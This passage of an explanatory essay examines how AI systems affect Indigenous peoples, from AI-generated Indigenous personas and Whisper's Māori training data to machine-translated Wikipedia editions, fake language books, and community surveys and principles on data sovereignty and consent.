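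Models newer and more capable than any in these studies are now in use. They probably have more knowledge of Tibetan medicine and Igbo funerals, and some of the scores above would be higher today. It is less clear that their defaults have changed. In the border study, answers were no better when the model could confirm the relevant fact, so a model with more knowledge could still give the same one-sided account. Researchers could test this by repeating the TreeProbe follow-ups, which need only a model and the existing questions.

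Researchers could also adapt the design for an Indigenous people, using answers from that people, from a better-known neighbour and from science. Zahra and colleagues recommend that members of the affected communities review a test before anyone relies on it to deploy a system. For Indigenous knowledge, the community would have to be involved much earlier, because its members would need to write down the correct answers. Publishing those answers would expose the knowledge to future data collection, and some of it should not be public at all. A community could instead write questions that outsiders have no right to have answered and count how often a model answers them, which would not require revealing any correct answers.

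## What has been observed in systems in use

Controlled tests can't cover everything people do with AI, such as selling jackets, writing encyclopaedia articles or transcribing radio broadcasts. Journalists, fact-checkers and language teachers have recorded some of these uses. Their reports name the account, book or software involved, so they are good evidence that something happens, and often of how. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because people rarely report AI output that caused no problems.

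### Invented people

In January 2026 an account called Bush Legend had nearly 200,000 followers across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Its host, Jarren, looked like an Aboriginal man and told stories about Australian animals. Guenzler (2026) reported in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* that Jarren was AI-generated and that the account belonged to Keagan Mason, a South African living in New Zealand. Many followers seemed to think Jarren was real. The profile pages disclosed that the visuals were AI, and some videos had a watermark, but Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated* questions whether people scrolling through videos ever open a profile.

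The complaint about Jarren is that an outsider invented an Indigenous expert without any community's consent, as the OECD's *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation* (2026) also records. Unlike a real Aboriginal storyteller, Jarren has no relatives or elders to answer to for the stories he tells. Poor categories and a shortage of data do not explain this case, because the software did what its user wanted, and more photographs of Aboriginal people would only have made Jarren more convincing.

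In other cases people did the mislabelling themselves. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced a video of a woman fighting off a US immigration agent to a series of near-identical AI clips. The women in the clips seemed meant to be South or Central American, and the original account never called this woman Cherokee. An Instagram user who reposted the video added a caption in which the woman declares herself "a Native American Cherokee". In July, Tereszcuk (2026) described in *Prebunk* AI videos in which people appear to mock Native Americans selling Indigenous-style jackets. The scenes were invented to provoke outrage, and the resulting likes and shares advertised jackets from a dropshipper, a seller who holds no stock and has suppliers ship the goods.

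In *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (O'Malley, 2026), Koyah Morgan-Banke, a 20-year-old model and designer from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations in Canada, says she now competes with computer-generated models for jobs. She is also studying neuroscience, where she finds AI exciting because it makes data analysis much easier.

### Many nations, one look

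*The growing artificial intelligence threat* (2026), Native America Calling's announcement of a radio discussion with Diné, Hopi and Gamilaroi scholars, describes a flood of "vaguely Native" images with little connection to any actual culture. This is closer to a problem of categories. The United States recognises more than 570 tribes. Shane Balkowitsch, a photographer in North Dakota, complained in Native Max Magazine's *Native Fashion in AI* that image generators merge them all into one.

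The magazine tested this in 2023 with a free generator called Imagine. A writer asked for an Oglala Lakota beaded evening gown on a Native American model, and at first got blonde women in headdresses. She told the program to exclude both. The models that followed were thin, with stereotyped faces, and mostly looked as if they came from the High Plains, where the Oglala Lakota live, so the region was right for this request. A High Plains face in response to a request for Coast Salish or Inupiaq designs would count as merging. She made those requests too, but the article does not report how the results differed.

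A fair test would use the names of many peoples and ask their members to identify the pictures without seeing the requests. If the system merged different peoples, the test would not show why. There may be few photographs of Inupiaq clothing online, or there may be plenty captioned "Native American" without naming the people. Researchers would have to check the captions to find out which.

Some of the sameness may not come from AI. Marlena Myles, a Dakota, Mohegan and Muscogee artist, told the magazine that everyone has ribbon skirts now, and that the shared "pan-Indian" identity behind this is a bigger issue than AI. She had used the generator Midjourney to make images of Native people on the moon and aboard the Titanic, because she had grown up seeing them only as figures from the past. She does not call the results Native art. University of London Press' *Artificial Intelligence, Art and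 Indigeneity* documents a larger project in which Indigenous artists and writers from several Latin American countries have been responding to image generators since 2023.

Balkowitsch worries most about false history. Another Midjourney user had asked for a tintype, a type of nineteenth-century photograph, of a "lost New Mexico tribe" and got an image of a solemn girl who never existed. If a picture like that enters a stock-image library tagged "Native American", a textbook editor may buy it thinking it shows a real historical person.

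### Whisper's 1,381 hours of Māori

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a program that transcribes speech and translates it into English. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the training data as 680,000 hours of audio from the web, paired with whatever text accompanied it. The paper's breakdown by language includes 1,381 hours of Māori, a figure that started an argument.

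The breakdown lists 1,381 hours of audio labelled Māori, all of it under translation, meaning that it is paired with English text. It lists no Māori audio with a Māori transcript, though people usually take the figure to mean transcribed Māori speech. One program guessed the language of each recording and another guessed the language of its text. If the two guesses matched, the researchers used the pair as transcription data. If they differed, the researchers kept the pair as translation data when the text was English and discarded it otherwise.

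Under this rule, if the first program mislabels an English recording as Māori, its English captions count as a translation from Māori. This happened on a large scale with Welsh, which had the fourth most translation data of any language, ahead of French and Spanish. When the researchers checked, most of the "Welsh" was English. They report no such check for Māori, so the real number of hours could be well below 1,381. It probably isn't zero, since Māori programmes with English subtitles would also be counted.

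The effect on users shows up in the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the software gets wrong, leaves out and wrongly adds, and N is the number of words actually spoken. It can exceed 100 per cent if the software adds enough words. The figures below are for the best version of Whisper in the paper, on recordings of people reading sentences aloud. The last column scores translation into English, and higher is better.

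| Language | Hours with a transcript | Hours with an English translation | Word error rate | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 438,218 | – | 4.2% | – |
| Welsh | 73 | 8,263 | 33.0% | 13.0 |
| Māori | 0 | 1,381 | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| Yoruba | 0 | 432 | 94.8% | 1.4 |
| Shona | 0 | 279 | 121.0% | 1.8 |

Whisper got more than one in three Māori words wrong, compared with about one in 24 English words. It had no transcripts for Māori, Yoruba or Shona, but it did far better in Māori than in the two African languages. This may be because some of the text that the software labelled English was really Māori or full of Māori words.

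### The objection, and the case for inclusion

In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, four people at Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that archives and promotes the language, objected to this (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They acknowledge that transcribing many languages with one model is ground-breaking. Their main questions, which Willison (2023) quotes, are where the developers got Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release that to everyone. These questions would still apply even if most of the recordings turned out to be English, because nobody asked the Māori speakers in the rest for permission.

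OpenAI did not respond when asked to comment for Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*, proposed working with Māori on how their data may be used and retraining Whisper without the language. Another user, Sanchit Gandhi, replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model because only OpenAI had the training data. Whisper assigns one of 99 language labels before transcribing, and he suggested that anyone running it could set the probability of the Māori label to zero so that it never transcribes in Māori. This would take transcription away from Māori speakers without removing what the model learned from the recordings.

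There is a good case that the Māori language gains from being included. New Zealand's government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040, which will be harder if their phones and computers work only in English. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that generative AI "can absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages, but he objected to outsiders deciding when and how. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation* summarises an experiment in which Te Hiku trained Whisper further on recordings in its care. The resulting model made far fewer errors and supplied punctuation, but Te Hiku refused to put it into service. Te Hiku could refuse because it had already built its own transcription tool, an alternative most peoples lack. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes the tool.

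But a language may not have to be in the original training data for its speakers to benefit. Baniwa, from the north-western Amazon, is not on Whisper's list of training languages. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) reports adapting the model with about 32 minutes of transcribed speech and reaching a word error rate of 37.5 per cent, close to the figure for Māori. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the Baniwa clips averaged 1.4 seconds and contained only single words or short phrases. The test set also seems to have been tiny, since further training raised the error rate to 40.0 per cent, the increase that one more mistake in 40 words would produce. If larger trials confirm the result, a people could adapt the finished model locally without giving OpenAI its recordings.

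Speech software can also help with recordings that outsiders should not hear. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora* (2022) deals with archives in which a linguist asks questions in English and a speaker answers in an Aboriginal language. The software transcribes the English so that somebody with authority over the archive can skim the questions and decide which recordings others may work on. The word error rate was 10.1 per cent after training on 65 minutes of speech, and training on as little as 39 seconds improved on the unadapted model.

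All these successes are with language. Software can transcribe an elder's account of a plant without deciding whether the account is medicine or folklore, so good transcription avoids the hardest problems with categories.

### Encyclopaedias and dictionaries that nobody wrote

MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, he began by deleting almost everything in it, because he thought the edition could not survive otherwise. The article also reports that volunteers working in four African languages estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several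 sentences contained uncorrected machine translation.

The Inuktitut figure is the share of pages that contain some machine text, so the share of all text that is machine text must be lower. The African figures are guesses, but they come from the people best placed to make them.

Larger Wikipedia editions also have machine translations, but they have more people to catch the mistakes. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted a number of paid translators after finding that the translators' AI had swapped sources and added unsourced sentences. In June 2026, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that he did not trust AI to edit articles directly. He said that newer models invent less, but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Restrictions like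 these depend on editors who can read the language, and a small edition may have none.

The same problem appears in books, where there is also a profit motive. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin, the language of the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, and collects books about it. She ordered a new one from Amazon and found that the layout was pleasant but many of the translations were wrong. Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* reports that somebody invents an author who has supposedly taught the language all their life, and changes the author's name and community for each new language. Other affected languages include Plains Cree, Inuktitut and Yurok, according to Academica Group's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property*.

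In *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, the linguist Arppe (2024) set out to show systematically that the Plains Cree books were gibberish, hoping to get them taken down. The volume with sample pages was about adjectives, a subject taken from English grammar, since Plains Cree mostly uses verbs where English uses adjectives. Amazon removed a questionable Plains Cree book after the Canadian Indigenous broadcaster APTN asked about it. An Amazon spokesman told APTN that the company has rules about which books it lists, whether or not AI wrote them (APTN News, *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book after being contacted by APTN News*).

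Scarce training data explains most of this, apart from the adjectives. Models write bad Cree mainly because they were trained on little Cree text. McLeod-Shabogesic spotted the errors because she knows the language, but the people most likely to buy such a book are beginners, who would learn the errors as correct.

### How machine text gets back into training data

Developers collect web text again every few months. If a program has filled the Inuktitut Wikipedia with poor Inuktitut, language identification software will probably still label the pages Inuktitut, and the next model will learn from them. Its users then publish more machine text, which later models learn from. The same quantity of machine text does far more damage in a small language. Three million words would be a tiny share of the English text online, but they would make up 60 per cent of the total in a language that had two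 million words online before they were added.

A simple model shows how much this share matters. Suppose machines write a share s of the text in every round, people's own text has an error rate h, and a model adds d to the error rate of whatever it learned from. If the error rate is e in one round, in the next it will be

e′ = (1 − s)h + s(e + d),

and after many rounds it settles at

e* = h + sd / (1 − s).

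With d at 5 percentage points, the loop adds only 0.3 points when machines write 5 per cent of the text, 7.5 points when they write 60 per cent, and 45 points when they write 90 per cent. Errors therefore level off as long as people keep writing, but become very large if people nearly stop. The value of d is invented, and the model ignores what a system learns from older text and other languages. Translation software is also improving, which lowers d. If the software were good enough and a speaker of the language checked its output, it could even enlarge a small Wikipedia without harming it.

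The evidence on the size of the loop is incomplete. The Wikipedia estimates suggest the share of machine text is large in at least five languages. That text probably reaches training data, because Wikipedia and Bible sites dominate the small-language parts of datasets such as FineWeb2. None of these reports measured whether models then get worse in Inuktitut or Greenlandic.

Radford and colleagues tried to remove machine-made transcripts from Whisper's training data, citing research in which mixing human and machine text made translation systems significantly worse. They looked for signs such as text all in capitals or without commas. A later inspection by hand found some transcripts that they had missed. The inspectors began with sources that were both large and full of errors, which is efficient but probably means that the smallest languages are checked last.

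Measuring the rest of the loop would not be very difficult. Researchers could train one model on the Inuktitut Wikipedia from before machine translation became common, train another on a recent copy cut to the same length, and ask Inuktitut speakers which model's output is better written. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so most of the material already exists.

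## What Indigenous people and organisations say they want

When Te Hiku Media objected to Whisper, its main complaint was that nobody had asked permission. The views of four people at one broadcaster cannot show what all Māori want, let alone hundreds of other peoples. But several researchers have now asked Indigenous people directly what they want, and Indigenous organisations have been drawing up demands about data since the 1990s.

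### Teachers in Hawaiʻi

Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and they are also adopting AI quickly. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, studied how teachers cope with both. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which has a programme taught only in Hawaiian. Twenty-two educators took part. Fifteen had already used AI in their teaching, and about 40 per cent had used it for something to do with Hawaiian culture.

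Each workshop opened with a short talk about what generative AI can do and how it can be biased. The teachers then described their own experiences, discussed output from ChatGPT and Gemini, and sketched tools to help them check such output.

In one example, ChatGPT described Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi by saying that people initially welcomed him, that tensions grew, and that his visit "ended tragically" with his death there in 1779. It did not mention that Cook had tried to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruling chief of the island of Hawaiʻi, or that his crew brought venereal diseases and tuberculosis, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. Nothing in the answer is false, though "tragically" suggests that Cook's death was the one that mattered. The answer fits Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure well, since an equally short one could have included the kidnapping.

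One teacher asked ChatGPT to organise the year's *moʻolelo* (traditional stories) and noticed that it mixed up two stories about Māui. Others disliked a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a fruit they associate with the plantations and colonisation, and would have preferred *kalo* (taro). But the teachers did not simply want more Hawaiian content. Some complained that pictures of a Hawaiian classroom showed only Polynesian children, when by one participant's estimate about 30 per cent of the pupils at their school were white.

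Participants in the fourth workshop wanted to know not only the author and title given in an ordinary citation, but also who the author's *kumu*, or teacher, was, and who had taught that teacher. "You're always going back to who was their teacher?" one of them said. A proverb or a *moʻolelo* can have several legitimate interpretations, so a teacher often can't check an AI's version against a single correct one. Knowing the line of teaching behind an interpretation helps the teacher decide whether to trust it. Muslim scholars have long judged reports about the Prophet in a similar way, by the chain of people who passed them on.

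Zhao and colleagues drew a mock-up in which a user clicks on a source and sees this genealogy. Building the tool would be much harder, because few web pages name the person who taught their author, and no filter could recover that information from a web crawl. Somebody would have to compile it, and some sources exist only on paper or in memory. Even with that information, researchers can't yet reliably trace a language model's answer to particular sources. The tool seems more feasible for a system that looks up documents in a collection that teachers maintain. The collection would probably have to be private, because participants in the same workshop were afraid to put their Hawaiian-language materials online, where people hostile to Hawaiians might misuse them.

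Teachers in other workshops wanted to see which perspectives an answer includes and omits, and wanted pupils to have a way to flag biased output. Zhao and colleagues warn that calling an omission a difference of perspective can understate the problem. Whether Cook tried to kidnap the chief is a question of fact, and an answer that presented the kidnap attempt as the Hawaiian view would still mislead a pupil.

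These are the views of teachers in Hawaiʻi, not all of whom are Native Hawaiian. Some participants in the second workshop had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, and saw nothing wrong with the pineapples. All the participants taught elementary school on one island and had volunteered to stay after school, so teachers who dislike AI may be underrepresented. The researchers had also just given a talk about bias, which may have prompted participants' comments about it. The request for genealogies is better evidence because it seems to have come from the participants.

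### Other interviews and surveys

*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) reports a survey of 22 Indigenous activists, teachers and community leaders in the Americas. Seventeen said their communities place no restrictions on sharing their language with outsiders, and one wrote that nobody has the right to restrict the spread of their language. A large majority thought machine translation would benefit their language, for instance in hospitals and government offices.

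They were more careful about particular subjects. Fifteen approved of translating everyday talk, and 14 approved of translating each of three other subjects: medicine, science and education, and culture and traditions. When asked what software should not translate, several named ceremonies, sacred songs or religion. Some worried that translation would expose community meetings, which they currently keep private by speaking their language. So people can be happy to share a language without wanting to share everything said in it, and a developer who treats a Cherokee corpus only as "Cherokee text" cannot respect that distinction.

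Some participants also objected to Western religion. Much of the text in small languages in web datasets comes from Bible sites, and the researchers recommend that developers avoid text from these sites unless they have a close relationship with the community. Following this advice would leave many languages with almost no training data, and Indigenous Christians might disagree with it.

Opinions varied widely on who should own the data. The community was the most popular choice (29.4 per cent), followed by the speakers who contributed (20.6 per cent), but about 17 per cent chose the outside research group. (The percentages seem to be shares of 34 answers, because people could apparently pick more than one.) Respondents also split almost evenly over whether researchers should publish an experimental translator that still makes mistakes. Supporters thought people could improve it, while opponents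 feared that learners would pick up its errors, as may already be happening with the Cree and Anishinaabemowin books sold online.

Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia were warier of AI. *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) reports limited trust and, in many cases, a willingness to refuse to use AI. The evidence comes from an online survey of 36 people and yarning circles, a form of group conversation, with 22 participants (Carlson and Worrell, *Relational Futures*). The researchers also showed people a picture of an "AI Elder" that might help someone reconnect with their culture. Participants asked who it would speak for and who it would answer to. Elders have authority partly because of their obligations to a community, and software has no such obligations. More accurate training data would not resolve this objection.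 The same objection explains part of what was wrong with Jarren, the invented Aboriginal storyteller.

Yet one participant's biggest concern was "that we get left behind", because people who stay out of AI have no influence over how developers design it. The article gives themes and quotations rather than percentages, so it can't show how common either view was.

Participants in a focus group and a 33-question survey at Six Nations in Ontario accepted a more limited role for AI. Six Nations Polytechnic's *Community Grounded Perspectives on AI in Indigenous Language Learning* reports that they wanted help with pronunciation and tools they could use on a phone in short bursts between family duties. They thought AI should at most supplement learning from other people, and doubted it could handle the grammar of Haudenosaunee languages. The college does not state how many people took part.

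*What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) reports a nationwide survey of people who speak Indonesia's local languages. Their most urgent needs were translation and searching for information. They were enthusiastic about better technology but worried about privacy, bias and the use of public data to train AI. Many respondents would not count as Indigenous in the international sense, since the local languages include Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers.

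Inuit partners of the project *IKTRACE* (2026), which uses software to find Indigenous knowledge in academic papers, asked for control over how writers position their communities when describing what those communities know. This demand is about categories, and surveys about privacy or translation would miss it. It would still apply if every fact in a paper were correct and the community had agreed to its publication.

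### Larger samples and the problem of volunteers

Samples this small give imprecise estimates, even when a large majority agrees. In the translation study, 17 of 22 people gave positive answers. If they had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 92 per cent. But they were volunteers, most of whom the researchers had found online or already knew.

Who volunteers can matter more than how many do. Suppose a share p of a community favours AI, and supporters are r times as likely as everyone else to attend a workshop about it. The expected share of supporters in the room is

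pr / (pr + 1 − p).

If 40 per cent of a community favours AI and supporters are three times as likely to attend a workshop, supporters will make up 67 per cent of those attending. Holding more workshops like this would not correct the bias. The opposite bias is also possible, because a study advertised as about sovereignty may attract people who already distrust technology companies.

Larger surveys exist, but they mostly cover topics other than AI. *Privacy Survey 2026* (2026), from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, covered 1,245 adults in March 2026, including extra Māori respondents who brought the number of Māori to 428. The margin of error for Māori was at most 4.7 percentage points. The survey found that only 21 per cent of Māori trusted government agencies, compared with 31 per cent of the whole sample, and that Māori were more likely to worry about facial recognition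 in shops and policing.

The Māori technology ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru writes in *AI and data governance* that Māori communities are not fundamentally opposed to facial recognition but want to help design it before anyone deploys it. He notes that a government trial gave inconsistent results for people with *moko*, traditional facial tattoos.

The largest sample comes from the United States. Feir and Wellhausen (2024), in *Data Sovereignty and Development*, analysed 2021 responses from 1,956 self-identified Native Americans on whether tribes should share financial data. Thirty-five per cent agreed that their tribe should not share it, 17 per cent disagreed, and 48 per cent chose neither. When the question mentioned an economic benefit to the respondent's family, to their tribe or to all Native Americans, more than 35 per cent supported sharing in each case.

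The wording may explain part of that rise. The first statement was negative, so supporters of sharing had to disagree with it, while they had to agree with the three later ones. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which would lower support on the first statement and raise it on the others. But support also rose across the three later statements, which all had the same form, as the benefit spread from the family to all Native Americans. The survey also took place soon after a leak of financial data that tribes had given to the US Treasury, which probably made people more cautious than usual.

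These results suggest that many people have no fixed opinion on sharing data until they know what it is for. But a financial record is very different from a ceremony, and an economic benefit might not persuade many people to share a ceremony.

### Principles for datasets

Indigenous organisations have made more specific demands than most individuals in these studies. In 1998, First Nations people overseeing a health survey in Canada drew up the principles now called OCAP (Ownership, Control, Access and Possession). Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, can access it no matter who holds it, and ideally keeps it in its physical possession. A developer who follows OCAP can't copy a collection to its own servers and offer only an acknowledgement in return.

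OCAP binds researchers who sign an agreement that includes it or accept funding on that condition, but it isn't a law. A company that takes a First Nation's stories from the open web usually hasn't signed any agreement that would bind it to OCAP.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 for wider use. CARE stands for Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics. Feir and Wellhausen explain that the principles supplement an earlier set, which says scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The earlier principles can work against Indigenous peoples, because a recording that is easy to find and reuse is also easy to put into a training set. An archive could publish a restricted song with perfect technical documentation and satisfy all four earlier principles while violating CARE.

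CARE is voluntary too. The alliance has since issued a communiqué on AI. According to the University of Waikato's *Indigenous AI*, it calls for Indigenous leadership, transparency, ethical safeguards and impact assessment. In 2025 the engineering association IEEE issued a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, and the California Natural Resources Agency's *Data Sovereignty for Tribal Stewardship Takeaways* (2026) directs readers to it. A provenance record would be a good place to record the lineage of teachers that the group on Oʻahu wanted. Developers can ignore a recommended practice, but a government or a library could require it in its contracts.

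The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence position paper (2020) grew out of two workshops in Honolulu in 2019, and most of its contributors came from Indigenous communities in Aotearoa, Australia, North America and the Pacific. Besides control of data, they wanted developers to start with a particular community and its protocols, and to recognise that all computing technology, including its categories, is cultural. For a dataset, this would mean that a community helps decide the labels before anyone collects the data. The paper is not binding, and its contributors say there is no single Indigenous perspective for it to represent.

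### Declarations, consent and a treaty

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, has far more political weight. Article 31 recognises the right of Indigenous peoples to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, and their intellectual property over these. Its examples include seeds, medicines, oral traditions and designs, so it plausibly covers much of what is in dispute, although its drafters were not thinking of language models.

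Article 31 also calls on states to work with Indigenous peoples to protect these rights. The Declaration is not a treaty and does not directly bind states or companies. A country can give it legal force domestically, and Canada passed an act in 2021 that commits the federal government to making its laws consistent with the Declaration. Even in Canada, an Indigenous person who wants a story removed from a dataset would probably need to rely on a more specific law.

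Other articles of the Declaration require free, prior and informed consent for certain decisions. This means that a community agrees without pressure, before the activity starts and with full information, and has the option to refuse. Each part is difficult to apply to AI:

- A developer who asks after crawling the web is too late for prior consent.
- Informed consent requires knowing what the data will be for, and people use a general-purpose model for almost everything.
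- Consent is hardly free if the only alternative is a future in which no phone understands your language.

Most training data were also published for some other purpose. Feir and Wellhausen mention the Havasupai in Arizona, whose blood samples researchers used without proper consent. Many Havasupai had understood that the research was about diabetes and later learned that it went much further. A family who let a linguist record their grandmother for a dictionary could reasonably feel the same way about a chatbot trained on the recording.

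The only new treaty in this area covers just patent applications. Members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted the treaty, on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge, in May 2024. If an invention is based on such knowledge, the patent applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided it. The treaty doesn't require that community's consent or regulate training data. It binds only states that join, and takes effect only after fifteen have done so.

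AI could make even this duty easier to avoid. Suppose a company's model is trained on thousands of accounts of medicinal plants and suggests that a certain bark might reduce fever. The company develops a drug from the bark and applies for a patent. It may not know whose knowledge led to the suggestion, and in that case the treaty allows it to declare that it doesn't know the source. Better records of where training data came from would make that excuse less convincing.

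Two events in September 2026 show what current demands look like. Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, call for Indigenous peoples to have real authority over how AI uses their data, languages and knowledge. Their full article, which the United Nations (2026) published in its magazine *UN Chronicle*, makes five demands:

- Policies should treat Indigenous data sovereignty as a legal and ethical requirement, with communities taking part from the start.
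- Institutions that break data down by group should follow Indigenous-led protocols and ask who defines the categories and who can say no.
- Developers should seek free, prior and informed consent throughout a system's life.
- Indigenous people should sit on the bodies that set standards and audit systems.
- Developers should accept that communities will share some knowledge only under their own rules, and that nobody should digitise some of it at all.

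The second demand addresses the central issue in the dispute about categories, and no improvement in data collection could satisfy the fifth. But this is an opinion article by two researchers at the United Nations University. It is not binding and is not the UN's official position.

On 22 September, UNESCO, Microsoft and the research centre The GovLab convened a meeting in New York with Indigenous leaders, companies and others. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that the discussion focused on data commons, arrangements that let communities set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data. The meeting created no obligations. A related six-month programme will train and mentor five or six Indigenous-led initiatives. This is useful to those initiatives, but they are very few compared with the number of peoples concerned.

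### Inclusion, control or refusal

Most of these demands remain unenforceable, and Indigenous people disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some want general models to include them properly, some want separate systems under their own control, and others want no involvement with the technology.

Maren Nystad Storslett, a member of the Sámi Parliament's governing council in Norway, argued at a panel of the United Nations Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples that the national language models Norway is developing should reflect Sámi life. She said AI can keep a language usable in health care, schools and courts when few people have expertise in it, and that a health tool trained on unrepresentative data may give wrong assessments. Ole-Henrik Bjørkmo Lifjell, also of the Sámi Parliament, said at the Internet Governance Forum's *Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age*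 (2025) that large companies may see no profit in Indigenous languages, so they may remain excluded unless somebody presses for them.

TEDNA, an association of tribal education departments in the United States, favours adopting AI in schools under rules that tribes set. Its *Advancing AI in Tribal Education* (2026) mentions language revitalisation and preparation for work among the benefits. The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI), an organisation of tribal governments, also supports AI development. In a submission to the US government, NCAI (2025) accepted the aim of American dominance in AI and asked officials to respect treaties and tribal sovereignty in pursuing it.

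Inclusion is the quickest way to reach people who already use ChatGPT. But it usually requires a community to hand over data that it can't easily get back out of a trained model. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, also objects to where the money goes. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), she predicts that companies will take Māori data overseas and then sell Māori people answers about their own knowledge and ancestry. She and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on their own land.

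Craig's position has support from Māori who regard language data as a collectively owned *taonga*, or treasure, as *Translation and data ethics* (2026) describes. Yásnaya Aguilar Gil, a Mixe linguist in Mexico, has proposed building technology as *tequio*, the shared work that community members do for the common good. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a language platform that Hula people in Papua New Guinea already run themselves.

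Control costs money and requires engineers, and a model trained only on a small community's data would perform badly. A community is therefore likely to adapt a general model, as researchers did with Whisper for Baniwa, and so still depend on earlier choices by the company that built it. Calling a project a partnership doesn't guarantee the community control. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) observes that Indigenous people are less likely than others to start language technology projects, set their goals or control their budgets.

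Many of Carlson and Worrell's participants would refuse particular uses of technology without rejecting it altogether. Honor the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network, two Native-led environmental organisations in the United States, go further and reject generative AI and the very large data centres that power it. They argue that data centres threaten land and water and set tribes against each other, because one may profit while another is harmed. They want NCAI to stop promoting the technology for three years and to stop calling it data sovereignty.

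Supporters of inclusion sometimes share these worries. Storslett told the same UN panel that data centres and related mining put heavy pressure on Sámi territory, but she concluded that Sámi people need a place in the discussions. *International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples*, from the Indigenous biodiversity forum IIFB, describes other communities that combine ancestral knowledge with digital tools, including AI, to defend their territories.

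The three positions are more compatible than they seem, because each suits a different purpose. A people could want commercial phones to understand its everyday speech while keeping its recorded stories on its own servers and never recording a restricted ceremony. Refusal is most effective for the ceremony, because developers can't crawl what nobody has recorded. It does much less to protect material already online. The dispute over data centres is harder to resolve this way, because a tribe that refuses AI may still share a river with one that hosts a data centre.

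### Who can agree on behalf of a people?

Consent, control and refusal all require somebody to decide for a community, and communities often disagree about who that should be. The teachers on Oʻahu agreed that the community should govern any tool for checking AI. But participants in one workshop favoured oversight by state education agencies such as the Office of Hawaiian Education, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third were interested in letting each school decide.

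The argument between NCAI and its critics is also partly about who speaks for Indigenous people. Honor the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network say that NCAI claims to represent all of Indian Country but promoted AI without its members' collective agreement. They also point out that Google sponsored NCAI's convention, where they campaigned against a resolution in favour of generative AI and got it postponed. Their complaint about transparency is reasonable. But tribal governments are elected and no tribe elected either organisation, so it isn't obvious that they speak for more people than NCAI does.

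Feir and Wellhausen found that voters in tribal elections were more willing to share tribal data than non-voters. A tribal government that follows its voters may therefore share more than the community as a whole would like. Some peoples also have no central authority to make such decisions, or live in several countries with different governments.

The speakers at international meetings are also a selected group. The UN panel that heard Storslett also heard an Australian diplomat, herself a Kombumerri woman, who presented her government's policies, and a Russian professor who praised the technology company Yandex for offering 21 Indigenous languages. All three may have been right, but they had different employers and answered to different people. Microsoft co-hosted the New York meeting and might itself want the data.

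Decisions about sharing a language are particularly difficult because the speakers who agree to share it cannot do so only on their own behalf. If a few speakers give a company enough recordings, its software will work in the language for everyone, including outsiders whom other speakers wanted to keep out. Some Hopi people objected to the publication of a Hopi dictionary in the 1990s for similar reasons. Requiring every speaker's agreement would let one person block something that thousands want, but letting any speaker share the language would make collective ownership meaningless.

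A sensible approach is to let the people whom existing rules put in charge make each decision. In Timor-Leste a family may decide who can have a recipe, and a tribal council might decide whether to license an archive. For an ordinary language corpus, a public process with a right to withdraw recordings before training could be enough. This is slower than consulting whoever replies to an email, and developers will sometimes get conflicting answers. When they do, it is safer to leave the material out for now, since they can add it later.

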